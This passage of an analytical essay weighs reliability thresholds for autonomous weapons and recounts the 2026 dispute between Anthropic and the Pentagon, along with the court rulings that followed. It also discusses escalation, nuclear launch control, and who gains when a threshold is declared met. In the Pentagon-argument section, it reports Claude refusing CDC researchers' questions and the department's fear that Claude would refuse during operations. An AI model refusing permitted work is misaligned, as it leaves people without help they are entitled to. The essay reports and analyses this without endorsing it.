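The other part is that testers can measure an error rate only if each case has a right answer. There is a right answer to whether a vehicle was a tank, but often not to whether an attack would cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to its military advantage, because reasonable commanders disagree. If three military lawyers reviewed 1,000 recorded attacks and split two to one on 100 of them, testing software against their verdicts could not show that it judged proportionality correctly 99.9% of the time.

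The Red Cross also emphasises that the law of war places its duties on people, so commanders have to make these judgments and can't hand them to a weapon. A supporter of thresholds can accept this and have the commander make the judgment before launch, for a place and time where it will still hold. That works for tanks in an empty desert over the next 30 minutes, but not in a town, where a tank may drive up to a school after launch.

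People on opposite sides of the debate roughly agree on where autonomous weapons are more workable. Horowitz, who wants more of them, says they are easier to envisage in "cleaner" surroundings, and that attacking ships or aircraft is an easier case than judging whether a person is a combatant. Ramos, who wants people to make the lethal decisions in close combat, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

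**Refusal.** Soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, whereas an autonomous munition would carry them out. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, in which US troops killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers. He told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers.

Better performance makes this objection stronger. Reliability means performing "as required", so a perfectly reliable weapon would carry out an unlawful order without fail. A government that wanted to attack its own citizens would need the cooperation of 600 operators to supervise 200 munitions around the clock, but far fewer people to launch them unsupervised.

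My Lai also shows how weak this safeguard can be, because many soldiers obeyed. Engineers could build some limits into a weapon, such as a block on attacks near listed schools, and its records might expose an unlawful order later. But whoever controls the software can remove the block and delete the records. The objection supports keeping enough people involved that a few officers can't use a large force alone, which is a different requirement from having someone check each tank.

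Two opposing systems can each work as designed and still escalate into a fight. Suppose one side's patrol drones fire a warning burst at anything that comes within 2 km, and the other side's drones return fire whenever they detect a shot. Each system passes its own tests without errors, but when they meet, both may be shooting before anyone at either headquarters notices.

Something similar happened in automated trading on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. One large automated sale had set off a chain of reactions by other trading programs. In a 2020 RAND report, Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues described a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. However, a single game with invented weapons is weak evidence.

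An error rate per engagement doesn't measure this danger, which comes from the interaction between opposing systems. Testers could run both systems in one simulator if they had the enemy's software, but they rarely will. After 2010, US regulators introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. A force could similarly limit how many shots its drones fire before a person has to approve more. A person would then still control how far a fight spreads, even if the requirement to approve each shot were lifted.

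### Which objections better performance could answer

| Objection | Could better performance answer it? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is responsible | Partly, by making errors predictable | Nobody may be to blame for a particular death |
| Machines deny human dignity | No | Prior approval, at least for attacks on people |
| Machines misread context | Yes, where a right answer exists | A person to judge proportionality |
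| Machines do not refuse unlawful orders | No, it makes this worse | Enough people to prevent misuse by a few |
| Systems may escalate together | Only if testers have both systems | Limits on scale that only a person can lift |

Campaigners often raise both kinds of objection. Human Rights Watch warns of biased algorithms and poor recognition, problems that engineers could in principle fix and testers could check, but it also wants a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons outright. Someone who opposes these weapons only because they make too many mistakes should change their mind if the mistakes stop. The AI company Anthropic took a position close to this in 2026.

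### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's large language model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model.

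That autumn, while negotiating to put Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Over the next few months, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He wrote that the company based the proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing the department's military expertise.

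Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic found "virtually no progress" in the contract language it then received.

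In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) publicly refused on 26 February to provide AI for fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

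This is an argument for waiting, and it implies a threshold, but Amodei did not say what error rate would satisfy him or publish test results. He also argued that without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgment that trained troops do. That could be another claim about performance or something closer to the objection about refusal. His essay from the previous month, which the court also describes, called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", a concern that more accurate targeting would not remove.

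About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directed that the company be labelled a supply-chain risk and, according to Human Rights Watch, swiftly signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI that allowed "any lawful use". He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

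The Pentagon had its own argument about reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The department cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and the California court found nothing to suggest that the agency was dissatisfied with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

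Anthropic and the Pentagon used "reliable" differently. Anthropic meant that a weapon running on Claude would attack the right targets, while the Pentagon meant that Claude would do what a commander asked. The White House defines reliability as performing "as required" but doesn't specify who sets the requirements. By the Pentagon's standard, a model that refuses to pick targets without a person involved is unreliable, even if it refuses because it would pick them badly.

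Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled mostly for the company. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it due process, and that the company did not fit a statute aimed at sabotage by adversaries. She noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. She also noted that the department was still discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

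On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why". According to Steptoe, the dissenting judge thought that this statute, too, required malice.

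The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that reasoning, almost any AI supplier could manipulate its product, so the ruling gives the department wide discretion over which suppliers to exclude.

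The ruling still stands, as far as public records show. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

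The Pentagon has a reasonable interest in knowing before a battle whether a supplier objects to its plans. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Buying from another supplier would also have removed that uncertainty, and Amodei had offered to help with the handover. Neither ruling depended on whether Claude could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. Neither side has published test results showing how often a weapon that relied on Claude would choose the wrong target.

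### The case against waiting

Even people who accept a threshold in principle may say that a country at war cannot wait for a weapon to meet it. In June 2026 Semafor, summarising a Financial Times report, wrote that British defence officials were considering ending the requirement that humans always choose targets, though it did not report a decision. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Other NATO countries were having similar debates. Because British policy requires "context-appropriate" involvement, ministers might be able to relax the practice without changing that wording.

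The official is probably right about some adversaries, but that alone doesn't justify copying them. An enemy's indifference to its own weapons' errors does not make British weapons more accurate, and the law of war binds each side whether or not the other obeys it. The enemy's speed matters more, and is a good reason to let a defensive gun fire automatically, but a much weaker reason to let a munition that searches for parked tanks do so. A senior US special operations officer, also quoted by Semafor, said AI must "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered."

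A stronger argument against requiring live supervision is that jamming can make it impossible. Horowitz writes that US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and that this makes autonomous weapons increasingly critical. Where the link is usually down, a rule requiring live supervision amounts to a ban, and anyone proposing it should say so. But jamming doesn't make a munition safer to leave unsupervised, so a force that expects jamming has more need to know the munition's error rate without supervision.

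Delay can also kill soldiers. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that it is wrong to order someone to take a deadly risk that a remotely controlled aircraft could take instead, as long as the aircraft does the job equally well and justly. That argument could extend to drone operators near the front, whom the enemy hunts.

If a force keeps supervising the present munition for another six months, at 1,000 engagements a month, the earlier figures imply that operators would wrongly stop about 210 valid attacks and prevent about 60 wrong ones. If a fifth of wrong engagements hit friendly forces, as assumed earlier, about 12 of those 60 would have killed or endangered the force's own troops. Some of the 210 surviving tanks would also kill soldiers, and a force losing badly might reasonably decide that destroying those tanks matters more than preventing the wrong attacks. It would then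 be choosing a looser reliability threshold, which it should state.

### Nuclear launch

Several governments have rejected any reliability threshold for letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions. In 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia does not appear to have made a comparable public commitment. The Senate committee's defence bill would prohibit AI from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association, with no exception for systems that perform well in tests.

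Someone who believes in thresholds could reach the same result. Suppose a mistaken launch were a billion times as bad as a valid launch that a person wrongly stopped. With the munition's other figures, the break-even formula then gives a limit of about 1 error in 12 billion. Demonstrating that reliability would take nearly 40 billion error-free trials. No test could reproduce a real nuclear crisis, and commanders could not restore human control after the first mistake.

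In 2019, however, two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that faster missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated system to guarantee retaliation. They are right that time could be short, but that also leaves less chance to discover that a warning is false, as Petrov did in 1983.

The US exclusion is broader than the Senate's because it extends to actions "critical to informing" the president's decision, which could include sorting the warning data. The Senate text covers only the decision itself, and the committee left out a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting. A president with full authority over a launch could still act on a false report. Keating argues that keeping a human in the final decision is less comforting than it sounds, and cites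 the false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship.

Governments will sometimes insist on human control however reliable the machine has been, as they do with nuclear weapons. That doesn't show they should do the same for a tank-hunting munition, whose mistakes do far less harm and which testers can fly thousands of times.

### Who gains from declaring a threshold met

A manufacturer can sell more munitions once they no longer need operators. A commander can attack more targets with fewer people, and a ministry saves on salaries and radio links. All three gain from a finding that the munition meets the reliability threshold. If the finding is wrong, most of the harm falls on people in the search area, who have no part in the decision.

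Some people benefit if a weapon fails its reliability test. Testers get more work, units that supply operators keep their posts, and campaigners who oppose the weapon on principle can keep asking for a stricter limit. Anthropic also had interests, because its stand could appeal to staff and customers, and it had offered to do the research that would make such weapons reliable. These interests are another reason to set the limit and the test method before the trials begin.

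The Anthropic case may also change what developers are willing to tell the Pentagon. Hegseth counted it in other vendors' favour that they had never raised such concerns. Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in its rehearing petition that the appeals ruling leaves US firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company, warning that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" leads to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

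These officials wanted the ruling overturned, and the department says it acted on a real security risk. But a developer usually knows more than anyone else about how its model fails, and it now has a commercial reason to withhold that information. A contract could require developers to disclose known failures and protect them from penalties for doing so, while still letting the Pentagon buy from another supplier.
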